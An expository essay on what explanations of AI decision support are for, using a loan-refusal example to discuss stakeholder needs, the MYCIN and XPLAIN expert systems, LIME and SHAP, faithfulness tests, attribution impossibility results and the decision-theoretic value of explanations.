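# The Purposes of Explainability in AI Decision Support

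## What explanations of AI advice are asked to do

In AI decision support, a computer system gives a prediction or recommendation to a person, who then decides. Banks use such systems for lending, hospitals for diagnosis, employers for hiring and public agencies for awarding benefits. Often even the people who built a system cannot follow how it gets from its input to its output, and the research field of explainable AI, or XAI, tries to explain this. Researchers disagree about what the explanations should achieve. In *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector*, Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) use a definition that requires an explanation to make a system clear to a particular "stakeholder" and address that person's concerns. Different people have different concerns, so under this definition the purpose of an explanation depends on who it is for.

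### One refusal, five questions

Suppose a bank runs every loan application through a model that estimates how likely the applicant is to default. For one applicant the model gives a risk of 30 per cent, where the bank's usual limit is 20. A loan officer reads the score, looks through her file and refuses the loan. Five people want to know why:

- The developer wants to know whether the model has gone wrong here, and what to change in it.
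- The loan officer wants to know whether this was a score to follow or to overrule.
- The applicant wants to know what counted against her and what she can do about it.
- The regulator wants to know whether the bank treats applicants lawfully across thousands of such decisions.
- The bank's board wants to know whether the model is, on the whole, a sound basis for lending.

A model here is a mathematical function. Its inputs, called features, are facts about the applicant expressed as numbers, such as her income, the length of her credit history and her missed payments. Its output is a score. A training program fits the function to records of past loans, and the bank then applies it to new applicants. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of how people misread explanations, describes a model much like the bank's. It is a three-layer neural network, a stack of simple calculations that feed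 into one another. The researchers picked six features from the 23 in a standard home-credit dataset, and the network turns them into a single score for the likelihood of approval. The researchers class the network as opaque despite its small size.

Some models, such as small decision trees, are simple enough to read directly. The rest need a post hoc explanation, which comes from running a separate method after the output, without changing the model. Two well-known methods, LIME and SHAP, give each feature a number for its share in the output. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), the paper behind an IBM toolkit of such methods, also distinguishes local explanations, which concern a single output, from global ones, which describe how the whole model behaves.

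In decision support, there are two events to explain: the model produced a high score, and the officer went along with it. If the bank fully automated loan refusals, there would be only the first. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) point out in *Artificial intelligence explainability* that expert users, such as the officer, may have to answer legally and morally for acting on a prediction that does not affect them directly.

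Real banks do not always give the officer an explanation. Kuiper and colleagues interviewed staff at three large Dutch banks and two supervisory authorities. At one bank, a system assessed mortgages and showed middle-office employees a traffic-light colour, while older rule-based checks ran alongside it. The model behind the colours was a logistic regression, roughly a weighted sum of about ten variables, which is fairly easy to explain. The bank withheld the details from those employees to keep them from gaming the system.

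In *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks*, Zhou and Danks (2020) base what each person needs to know about a system on what that person can do. Developers can change the inside of the system, so they need to know about its architecture, training data, internal settings and any later adjustments. An applicant can at most control some of the inputs, so she needs to know how different inputs would have changed the output. In Zhou and Danks's example, a person can know that a system computes x² − y² without knowing whether, for example, it squares the two numbers and subtracts or multiplies their sum by their difference. Someone who can change only x and y has no use for that detail.

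The officer's needs are less settled. Zhou and Danks think users mainly need to know what the output is meant to indicate and when it is reliable. Arya and colleagues would instead show the officer similar past applicants and what the bank decided about them. The two proposals catch different errors. If the applicant is self-employed and the training records contain few self-employed people, a note on the model's limits would warn the officer, whereas the most similar past cases might look normal.

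For the board, Arya and colleagues suggest a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the complex one closely enough to show whether it generally relies on defensible factors. The regulator is also interested in the whole model but has to look beyond it. McDermid and colleagues say that how the training data were collected and prepared also needs explaining, for instance whether the data are balanced by gender or race, which an explanation of a single score does not show. In the Dutch interviews, banks and supervisors disagreed about how much an explanation should cover, and Kuiper and colleagues recommend separating what the law requires of the model from what it requires of the wider system around it.

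These answers can conflict. A list of the changes that would get the applicant approved is close to what the Dutch bank withheld from its own staff. A surrogate that matches the model in most cases may reassure the board and still be wrong about the applicant. Zhou and Danks conclude that intelligibility is valuable only as a means to people's goals, and that someone whose goals are fully served by a black box has no reason to ask for more. That seems right for one person at a time, but it does not settle whose goals the bank should serve when the officer is content and the applicant is not. Zhou and Danks also accept a moral, and perhaps legal, duty to explain decisions to the people affected.

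Sorting needs by role is sensible, but it rests more on reasoning about jobs than on measurement. McDermid and colleagues drew their list of purposes (among them compliance, confidence, challenge and improvement) from their own experience with developers, industry and regulators, and they call for empirical work to check it. The Dutch study consists of 13 interviews. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) adds some support, reporting that end users asked for help with practical reasoning and documentation, beyond an account of how the algorithm decided. But people in the same role differ. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) gives the example of a senior developer who can work from low-level metrics, while a new colleague needs more structure. It also warns that people often believe they understand an explanation when their understanding of the system is incomplete. An explanation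 suited to the role may therefore still fail, and *GFGE* (2026) extends this point to transparent models as well as plausible post hoc accounts.

### Two senses of "reason"

Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, imagine a bank telling an applicant that "the algorithm outputted a 'no'", which is true but useless. They compare this reply with a parent's "because I said so". They argue that a reason becomes an explanation only if it is relevant to the purpose of the question and lets the hearer act in a more informed way. If someone asks why a car is red, the wavelength of the reflected light is a good answer in a physics lesson, but police who were looking for a blue car need to hear that someone painted it. Besold and Uckelman add that an explanation need not be strictly true, so long as it approximates the truth. This allowance matters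 more in a bank than in a classroom, because an approximate account of a refusal could leave out the feature that decided it.

Asking for "the reason" is also ambiguous, and philosophers typically resolve this by distinguishing normative from motivating reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) defines a normative reason as a consideration that counts in favour of an act, and a motivating reason as one for which somebody acts. If a father sends his children to bed early because he wants to watch the football in peace, the football is his motivating reason. The children are also tired and have school in the morning, which is a normative reason for an early night but played no part in his decision.

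If the children protest and the father tells them that they need their sleep, he is rationalising. A rationalisation is a reason someone gives to defend a conclusion they reached in another way. Here the father presents a normative reason as if it had been his motivating one. Rationalisations are hard to catch because the stated reason can be a good one, as it is here, without having influenced the decision. If he had admitted to the football, he would have been honest about his motive but would have done little to justify the bedtime.

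A loan officer can rationalise a decision, for example by refusing an applicant because she dislikes him and then citing his score. A model has no motives, so the nearest counterpart to a motivating reason is what its computation did with the features. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches that computation. A faithful explanation might show that an applicant's postcode raised her score, but it would not settle whether a postcode is a fair ground for refusing anyone a loan. Answering that question requires a justification, which shows that good normative reasons support the decision or the system.

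McDermid and colleagues argue that XAI methods cannot supply this justification because they only describe the model. They may show that a feature has a large weight, but it has that weight because it helped produce accurate results in training. The people who built and approved the model have to supply any reason for letting the feature count. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, object to the common inference that a system is trustworthy because it is explainable. They also deny that justification requires explainability, since people can be justified in using a tool whose workings nobody has explained to them.

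### MYCIN and XPLAIN

Programmers encountered the difference between describing and justifying long before machine-learned credit scores. In the 1970s, Stanford researchers built MYCIN, a program to advise doctors on identifying the bacteria behind an infection and choosing drugs against them. It used several hundred "if–then" rules that the team had drawn from medical experts. According to the team's own history, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, MYCIN's explanations began with a debugging command, RULE, that displayed the rule in use as program code. At a weekly meeting, someone observed that showing the same rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to a doctor. RULE later became WHY, and the team added a second command, HOW.

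*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session with MYCIN. The program prompts the doctor to enter whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The screen then shows Rule 037. Under this rule, given what the program has already established about the organism's stain, shape and use of oxygen, an infection from outside hospital is strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale) that the organism belongs to a certain family of bacteria. Typing WHY again moves up a level to the rule that uses the family to identify the organism, while HOW moves down to the grounds for an earlier finding. Because the program displayed the rules it was actually running, there was little doubt that these answers were faithful.

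MYCIN's explanations left out the reasons its rules were correct. Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, tried to use the rules to teach medical students and found that the program helped them surprisingly little. For example, one rule bars the antibiotic tetracycline for patients under eight because the drug settles in growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. The program could apply the rule without this justification, and did not contain it. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalled knowing what every word of the rule meant but not understanding why it was correct. The omission matters for decisions as well as for teaching, because an expert who knows the justification for a rule can tell when to break it. A doctor who knows that tetracycline blackens teeth can see that this matters less if the infection is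 deadly and no other drug will work.

In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) tried to fill this gap. His test case was an older program for dosing digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to its poisonous one. In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows asked the program questions aloud. They asked about its method, the meaning of its prompts, and the justification for its advice, such as why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. The old program could only translate its code into English. For a patient with too much calcium in the blood, it reported setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.75. Swartout compared such programs to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

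His remedy was to have a second program write the dosing program and keep a record of its work. He gave it medical facts, such as that high calcium and digitalis both make the heart more liable to a dangerous rhythm, and general principles of treatment, such as giving less of a drug to a patient whose condition worsens its harmful effects. The second program searched the facts for conditions that fitted this principle, found high calcium and low potassium, and wrote steps to reduce the dose for each. When a doctor typed "why", XPLAIN could trace the step back to the danger to the heart.

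XPLAIN could do this only because people already knew the medicine and had entered it. The bank's model, however, gets its weights from patterns in past loans, and there may be no principle behind a given feature to record. Clancey later gave up the idea that the justification of a rule is an objective fact that someone can write down. By 1993 he held that people can construct any number of rationalisations for or against a rule as circumstances change.

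The MYCIN team eventually listed five reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Their survey of 200 physicians supported the last two, finding that good explanations were the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program. In *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks*, Yuan, Lim and Lu (2014) also blame poor explanation for doctors' reluctance to use systems that diagnosed about as well as specialists. But an explanation can persuade a doctor to accept bad advice as well as good, so acceptance is a weak test of whether it works.

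Later writers have mostly settled on one of five views of what that job is:

- An explanation should say why the output occurred.
- An explanation should help the decision-maker to decide better.
- An explanation should show that the system serves its intended purpose, the use for which its makers designed it and declared it fit.
- An explanation should give the affected person grounds to challenge the decision or to obtain a different one in future.
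- Explanation should give way to testing, because what matters is how well the system performs.

The choice among these purposes depends partly on whether people who receive explanations make better decisions, whether the stated reasons for an output or a decision are the real ones, and whether an explanation shows what causes an outcome or only what is correlated with it. All three points are disputed.

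## Explanation as an account of why the output occurred

On the simplest view, an explanation of a loan applicant's score should report what the model did with her data. The other purposes of explanation seem to depend on this one. Suppose a loan officer overrules a score because the explanation lists the applicant's postcode as the main factor. If the model ignored the postcode, the officer has corrected an error that did not exist. Similarly, an applicant who spends a year clearing a debt because the explanation cited it will not improve her score if the debt never lowered it. Developers arguably have the most to lose from an unfaithful explanation, because they have to repair the model.

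### Finding faults

A high accuracy figure can hide faults that need repair. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a program to sort newsgroup messages into Christian and atheist ones. It classified 94 per cent of unseen messages correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were atheist. The program's accuracy fell to 57 per cent on websites about the two subjects.

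The researchers also trained a version after removing many of the misleading words from the messages. It did worse on the newsgroups (89 per cent) but better on the websites (69 per cent), so a developer who relied on test accuracy would have picked the wrong program. Online workers with no expertise in machine learning usually picked the right one after seeing explanations from both.

In another experiment, Ribeiro and his co-authors deliberately built a bad classifier. They trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and then showed the same pictures with LIME's explanations. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. Some of the change could have come from taking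 a second look, since every student saw the pictures without explanations first. The fault was also easy for anybody to see once the explanations highlighted the snow.

Similar faults occur by accident. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) cites a medical network that had picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine and nothing about the patient's body. Rudin is a leading critic of post hoc explanations, but thinks even a post hoc explanation would have exposed this problem.

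Rudin worries mainly about explanations that match a model's outputs but not its workings. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model to approximate COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict reoffending. Their approximation depended on race, and they accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only facts such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. If so, a judge who treated the approximation as an explanation would misunderstand how the program works, however well the approximation predicted its scores.

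### LIME and SHAP

LIME assumes that even a complicated model behaves simply in the neighbourhood of a single case. For a loan applicant, it works as follows:

1. Make several thousand copies of her application, each with some details changed.
2. Run every copy through the bank's model and record the scores.
3. Give each copy a weight according to how closely it resembles the real application.
4. Fit a simple model, a weighted sum of a few features, to the recorded scores, so that errors on the closest copies matter most.
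5. Present the weights in that sum as the explanation.

Let *f* be the bank's model, *g* the simple one, and π(*z*) the closeness of a copy *z* to the real application. LIME looks for the *g* that minimises the sum of π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² over all the copies, using no more than a set number of features. Somebody has to choose that number and how quickly closeness falls off. Ribeiro and his co-authors acknowledge that if the model behaves very irregularly even near the applicant, there may be no faithful weighted sum. They suggest measuring how well *g* fits the copies and showing the user the result.

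SHAP starts from a different question: how did this applicant's score come to differ from the average? It borrows a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Suppose a model scores applicants out of 100 from only their income and their debt. With neither fact known, the score is 50. It is 40 with income alone, 45 with debt alone and 20 with both. The effect of each fact depends on which one the model receives first, so the Shapley value averages over the possible orders:

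| Order | Change from income | Change from debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 50 to 40: −10 | 40 to 20: −20 |
| Debt first | 45 to 20: −25 | 50 to 45: −5 |
| Average | −17.5 | −12.5 |

The two averages add up to −30, which is the whole fall from 50 to 20. Separately, the two facts lower the score by only 10 and 5 points, and the other 15 come from the combination of a low income and a high debt. SHAP splits those 15 points evenly between the two facts, so an officer who sees only −17.5 and −12.5 cannot tell that the combination caused half the fall.

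The phrase "with income alone" also needs interpreting, because most models cannot run with an input missing. SHAP typically fills the gap with values from other applicants and averages the results. This can produce unrealistic applicants, such as a student with a surgeon's salary. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by setting two conditions for faithfulness. The attributions must correctly predict what happens when somebody changes the model's inputs or internal state, and training must have prepared the model for changes of that kind. Without that training, the test shows how the model responds to unfamiliar cases, which may have little to do with how it scored the real applicant.

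### Models simple enough to read

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of opaque models with post hoc explanations. She says such explanations "must be wrong" somewhere. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to it, making the original model unnecessary. If an explanation matches in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the reader does not know which ones.

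In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen (2023) call post hoc methods "insincere-by-design" because they produce a reason after the fact that may not be the motivating reason for the decision. This is not quite rationalisation, since an algorithm such as LIME has no conclusion to defend, but a person can still rationalise by choosing the most flattering of several explanations.

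Rudin offers a three-rule replacement for COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. On data from one Florida county, it had similar error rates to COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1 per cent of those factors, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain an error. She suggests forbidding opaque models in certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable one performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would oblige sellers of opaque models to report how accurate readable alternatives are.

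Lending looks like a good place to try a readable model. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) describes an entry to a competition that used data from FICO, a credit-scoring company. Each of the 23 features in the data already meant something to a person. The paper argues that most learning methods perform about equally well on such data, so the entry used a readable model that adds up risks in two layers. The entry won a recognition award from FICO, according to *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021).

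Babic and Cohen also prefer readable models to post hoc explanations, but they expect some of them to be less accurate, especially in medicine, and want regulators to acknowledge that loss of accuracy openly. Mattioli and colleagues think that even when a readable model is accurate, any account of it that a person can understand will usually leave something out. They note that a complete account would include the model's full specification and all its training data, which nobody could take in.

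The usual objection to Rudin is that readable models do not scale to images and text. Unlike a labelled entry such as "income" in a loan file, a single pixel in an X-ray means nothing on its own. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there. She replies that designers can still build some forms of interpretability into deep networks without losing accuracy.

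Madsen and colleagues have since given a partial answer for text. Their company, Guide Labs, trained a language model called Steerling-8B on documents that it had labelled with more than 33,000 concepts, ranging from sports to ranked-choice ballot counting. A layer just before the output adds up a contribution from each concept, plus a remainder that no concept accounts for. The model came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. The loss in performance from the concept layer also stayed roughly constant as the researchers scaled up.

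This weakens the objection, but Steerling-8B has only 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and is much weaker than the strongest language models of 2026. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole network, since the layers that feed the concepts remain opaque. They also warn that a concept labelled "sports" may carry hidden information about gender. A bank using such a model could see how much "sports" contributed to an applicant's score without noticing that this contribution partly depended on gender.

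### Looking inside large models

Developers build most large models without a concept layer, so researchers have to study the internal computations after training. One tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to detect a given fact, such as the topic of a sentence, from the network's internal state. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the network may never use it. Another tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the internal state as a combination of a few features from a large set. Researchers have found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, emotional states and behaviour relevant to safety.

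Madsen and colleagues doubt that the features autoencoders find are the units in which the model computes. Autoencoders trained from different random starting points produce different sets of features, and in a 2026 comparison random autoencoders matched fully trained ones on some standard measures. A more direct check is to alter a feature and observe how the output changes. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this for 116 features inside a language model. SHAP's ranking of the features' importance correlated with their measured effects at between 0.25 and 0.28, where 1 would be perfect. SHAP did no better than chance at identifying whether a feature pushed the output up or down. The weights of a simple linear probe did better on direction, with a correlation of 0.41.

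By late 2026, researchers could name many things that a large model represents, and could often change its behaviour by altering those representations, but they could not fully explain why it produced a particular output. Madsen and colleagues still described the most capable AI systems as the least understood. Language models can describe their own reasoning in words, but those descriptions may not match the computation. A credit model with 23 inputs is much easier to explain, and most tests of faithfulness use models of roughly that kind or image classifiers.

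### Tests of faithfulness

An explanation of a real opaque model is hard to check because nobody already knows what the model computed. If developers knew, they would not need the explanation.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found a way to catch some failures without knowing the correct explanation. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. The researchers replaced the classifier's learned parameters with random numbers, which destroys what it has learned, and drew the maps again. They also trained classifiers on images with shuffled labels, so there was nothing real to learn. A map that explains the classifier should change a lot in both cases. Maps from a method called Guided Backpropagation hardly changed when the researchers randomised the network. They looked much like the output of an edge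 detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using a classifier. Two methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed both checks. Others gave mixed results. The shape of a bird remained visible in their maps after the researchers had randomised much of the network, although the signs of the attributions had changed.

These checks are now fairly standard, but researchers treat them as a minimum. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for reporting explanations, asks for at least one of them together with separate measures of faithfulness and stability. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites criticism of the randomisation check and uses it only as a complementary diagnostic. It also reports that one of its own methods was fairly insensitive to randomisation. A method that passes these checks responds to the model but may still describe it incorrectly.

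In a deletion test, which is more demanding, the researcher removes inputs in order of their supposed importance and measures how quickly the output changes. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) ran this test on 30 sales records drawn at random from about 175,000. Removing inputs in order of attribution worsened the forecasts far faster than removing them in random order, and restoring them in order of attribution improved the forecasts far faster. This is good evidence that the attributions carried information about the model. However, random order is a weak baseline, and an explanation could easily beat it while misranking the feature that decided a particular case.

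Researchers can also check explanations against known answers by using models or data they already understand. Ribeiro and his co-authors applied LIME to readable models that used at most ten features per case, and it recovered more than 90 per cent of those features. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) generated artificial data from known formulas, trained neural networks on them, and compared each method's ranking of the features with the formula's. When the formula was a weighted sum, LIME's rankings had a correlation of 0.70 with the true ones and SHAP's 0.64. When the formula multiplied features together, LIME fell to 0.23 and SHAP to 0.47. LIME's drop makes sense because it fits a weighted sum to any model. But Katakam's true rankings come from the formula, not the network, which may have learned something slightly different, so a faithful explanation could score lower because it reflects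 the network's own mistakes.

### When explanations disagree

Developers often notice a problem because two methods produce different explanations. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 had often seen this. One had two explanations of the same loan denial, and a past bankruptcy counted towards the denial in the first but against it in the second. The data scientist would have trusted the prediction given the first explanation but not the second.

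The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. The methods generally disagreed more on German credit records, which have 20 features, than on COMPAS data, which has seven. They also tended to disagree at least as much on neural networks as on simpler models. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86 per cent of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know.

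*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes reducing the conflict by training models so that explanation methods agree about them. That would spare developers some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. Katakam makes the same point about using agreement to measure quality. In his tests on real credit-default data, five methods did about equally well at finding the features that mattered most across all borrowers. So the methods may be adequate for describing a model in general and still conflict about one person's loan.

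Some of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, and an attribution that correctly answers one question can be useless for another. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a strong version of this for methods that are "complete" and "linear", including SHAP. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the gap between this applicant's score and the average, as −17.5 and −12.5 did. Linearity means that if a model only adds up separate effects, each feature gets the attribution it would have had on its own.

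If a model's only input is income, completeness requires income's attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the average score. An applicant with an average score therefore gets an attribution of zero, regardless of whether a slightly higher income would raise her score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same thing can happen to any feature in any model class rich enough to include ordinary neural networks. Someone who sees only the attributions then has no guarantee of predicting the effect of changing that feature better than by guessing. This is a worst-case result, and attributions could be more informative for real models, so the researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one about credit approval. They tested whether attributions could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was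 sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method beat guessing by much on images.

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding on the question first, then testing the model directly by changing the input and running it again. In one example with ten features, about 20,000 runs were enough to detect more than 90 per cent of real sensitivities with no false alarms, provided that the model's output could not change too abruptly. A bank can easily run a small credit model that many times. This is less practical with a large language model, and the number of runs needed grows very quickly with the number of features.

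*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features carry overlapping information, as income and the ratio of debt to income do, no ranking of them can be at once faithful to the model, stable when the bank retrains it, and complete in the sense of ranking every feature. Training can produce a model that relies mainly on either of two overlapping features, so the correct order may differ between two equally good models. A ranking that stays the same for both models is then wrong about one of them, unless it declares the features tied. The paper's proof was checked with Lean, a program for verifying mathematics, and the paper also reports unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets.

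One recommendation is to average SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and report a tie where the average does not separate two features. This shows a bank which features matter for predicting default in general. But only one of those models scored a given loan applicant, and if that model relied more on her income than on her debt ratio, a tie between the two does not explain her score. Averaging is therefore more useful to a developer studying the data than to an applicant who wants to know why she got her score.

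### What a faithful account leaves open

If these problems were solved, the bank could state exactly how its model arrived at a 30 per cent risk of default. The explanation might be that most of the excess risk came from the applicant's short credit history.

The officer would know what the model had and had not counted. If the applicant moved from abroad last year and has a long record with a foreign bank, the officer could see that the model had left that record out. Rudin makes a similar point about COMPAS, which does not consider how serious the current crime is, a fact that many judges may not know. But the officer would still have to decide how far to adjust the score, and it would help to know how often the model is wrong about recent immigrants. That information comes from the records of past loans, not from a description of how the model handled this one file.

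The applicant would learn that her credit history had counted against her, but not whether it should have, given that she has never missed a payment. She also cannot lengthen that history by trying harder. A counterfactual explanation might show that she would have been approved for a smaller loan, which she could not easily work out from a list of what contributed to her score.

The board's questions are mostly about the model's results and whether the bank should use it. Rudin's three rules for predicting arrest are about as transparent as a model can be, and anyone can see that a 19-year-old man falls under the first. A court that adopted them would still have to find out how many of those young men are never arrested again, and decide whether it is fair to treat a man as dangerous because of his age and sex.

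## Explanation as help in making a better decision

Many researchers think an explanation is valuable only insofar as it improves a decision, such as a loan officer's choice to approve or refuse a loan. On this view, even a perfectly faithful account of the model is worth nothing if it changes no decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, to make this value measurable.

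### What a scan is worth

In their main example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. They describe the decision in four parts:

- The states are the possible facts, here whether or not the patient has the disease.
- The actions are ordering the biopsy and not ordering it.
- The utility function scores each combination: 1 for a biopsy on a patient with the disease, 0 for one on a healthy patient, and 0.5 for no biopsy, whatever the patient's condition.
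- The signals are what the doctor sees before she decides, such as a scan, a model's risk score and an explanation of that score.

Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of every 100 patients have the disease. If the doctor knows nothing else, ordering a biopsy for everyone scores 0.4 on average and ordering none scores 0.5, so the best she can do is 0.5. Now suppose that scans look suspicious for 40 of the 100 patients, and that 80 per cent of those 40 have the disease. Of the other 60, about 13 per cent have it. The doctor can now treat the two groups differently:

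| Policy | Average score, 40 suspicious scans | Average score, 60 clear scans | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biopsies | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Biopsies for everyone | 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.4 |
| Biopsies after suspicious scans only | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.62 |

The scan raises the best possible average score from 0.5 to 0.62, so its information is worth 0.12. In general, let R(V) be the average score of a perfectly rational agent who sees a signal V, works out the probability of each state and takes the action with the highest expected score. The value of V is R(V) − R(∅), where R(∅) is the average score of the best single action without any signal. Nobody who sees only V can beat R(V) on average, so R(V) is a useful benchmark for real doctors.

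Information is valuable here only if it changes what the doctor does. If 48 per cent of the patients with suspicious scans had the disease, instead of 80 per cent, the scan would still distinguish higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. But a biopsy would score less than 0.5 on average in both groups, so the doctor would order none and the scan would have no value.

The benchmark judges choices by their expected results, so a doctor is not penalised for bad luck. Fok and Weld (2023) point out in *In Search of Verifiability* that research on reliance, by contrast, usually counts following the system as appropriate if the system turns out to be right and inappropriate if it turns out to be wrong. Suppose two loan applicants have identical files, the model predicts that neither will default, and the loan officer follows it both times. If one applicant defaults, the officer's reliance counts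 as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although she had no way to tell the two apart. Fok and Weld would call it appropriate to follow the system whenever it is likely to do better than the person.

### Three values of an explanation

Guo and colleagues use the benchmark to define three values. The theoretical value is how much better a decision-maker could do by using everything in the input perfectly than by making the best choice without it. For the scan, this is 0.12. It depends on the decision and is the same for every explanation, so researchers can calculate it before designing one. If it is tiny, better explanations can't improve the decision much.

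The human-complementary value is the part of that gain people do not already achieve through their own decisions. Suppose the doctor reads the scans herself, recognises only 20 of the 40 suspicious ones, and orders biopsies for those 20 patients. Her average score is 0.56, which leaves 0.06 to gain.

The behavioural value is the improvement that an explanation actually causes. Researchers can estimate it by randomly choosing which doctors see the explanation. If those doctors recognise 30 of the 40 suspicious scans, they score 0.59, and the explanation's behavioural value is 0.03. That number is hard to interpret on its own, but here it is half of the largest improvement any explanation could have achieved.

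These figures can mislead if doctors start out worse than someone with no information. Doctors who ordered biopsies for everyone would score 0.4. If an explanation raised them to 0.62, its behavioural value would be 0.22, which is more than the whole theoretical value. But 0.1 of this could have come from the doctors learning that ordering no biopsies is better than ordering them for everyone. The human-complementary value can also mislead, because Guo and colleagues calculate it by passing the doctor's decisions to an ideal reasoner who knows how to interpret them. A doctor who always ordered the wrong biopsies would appear to have nothing to gain, since the ideal reasoner would reverse every decision.

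They also estimated these values from hospital records that included chest X-rays, and again found a theoretical value of about 0.12. Examples of similar past patients carried more information about the disease than LIME or SHAP did, but every kind of explanation carried far less than the X-rays, so any large improvement would have to come from helping doctors read the X-rays better. The doctors' decisions seemed to capture almost none of the available value. However, the researchers had to reconstruct those decisions from written radiology reports with a rule-based program, and they used blood tests for heart problems to determine who had the disease. The estimate shows how the method works, but it is weak evidence about how well doctors choose biopsies.

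### An ideal reasoner needs no explanation

LIME and SHAP compute their explanations from the model's input and output. Guo and colleagues prove (Proposition 1) that an explanation of this kind is worthless to an ideal reasoner who already has both. If X is the input, Ŷ the output and Z the explanation, then R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ). Anyone who knows the input and output could in principle calculate the explanation, so seeing it gives them no reason to change their estimate of the probability of disease. The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that if you can produce one signal from another without knowing the true state, the original is at least as valuable for every decision.

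By the same reasoning, an ideal reasoner who has the model's entire input does not need its prediction either. So the proposition is hardly an argument against explanations in particular, since it would make AI advice useless too. Unlike the ideal reasoner, real doctors do not know how every pattern in a scan relates to disease, and the model may have learned from more scans than any of them will ever see. The proposition does establish that when users have the input, an explanation can benefit them only because they cannot extract all the information in it themselves.

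People can make poor decisions for different reasons, so they may need different explanations. A doctor might miss a faint shadow on a scan, and an explanation that highlights it could help her see it. If she understands the risks but chooses carelessly because she is in a hurry, an explanation could help her judge whether the model is right, for example by showing whether it relied on the parts of the scan she would expect. Someone who knows nothing about scans or the model has no basis for that judgement and would need something more direct, such as how likely the prediction is to be correct.

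Designers should therefore find out what people already notice. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts SHAP to divide up the value that a model's output adds to a person's initial judgement, rather than the output itself. A loan officer who always spots missed payments gains little from a chart with missed payments at the top. Highlighting a combination of income and debt that she tends to overlook would help her more. In an online experiment on house prices, people who saw both versions of SHAP improved their estimates somewhat more than people who saw only the ordinary one. The researchers had disguised two features so that participants could not interpret them, which guaranteed that the model's output could add something to their judgement.

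The choice of model matters for the same reason. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that a system should be judged by its value when combined with what the person already knows, which doesn't necessarily increase with its accuracy. In the house-price experiment, two models were about equally accurate, but the one that used the disguised features could add much more to people's own guesses. A bank that picks the most accurate model could get one whose predictions mostly match what its officers would have concluded anyway.

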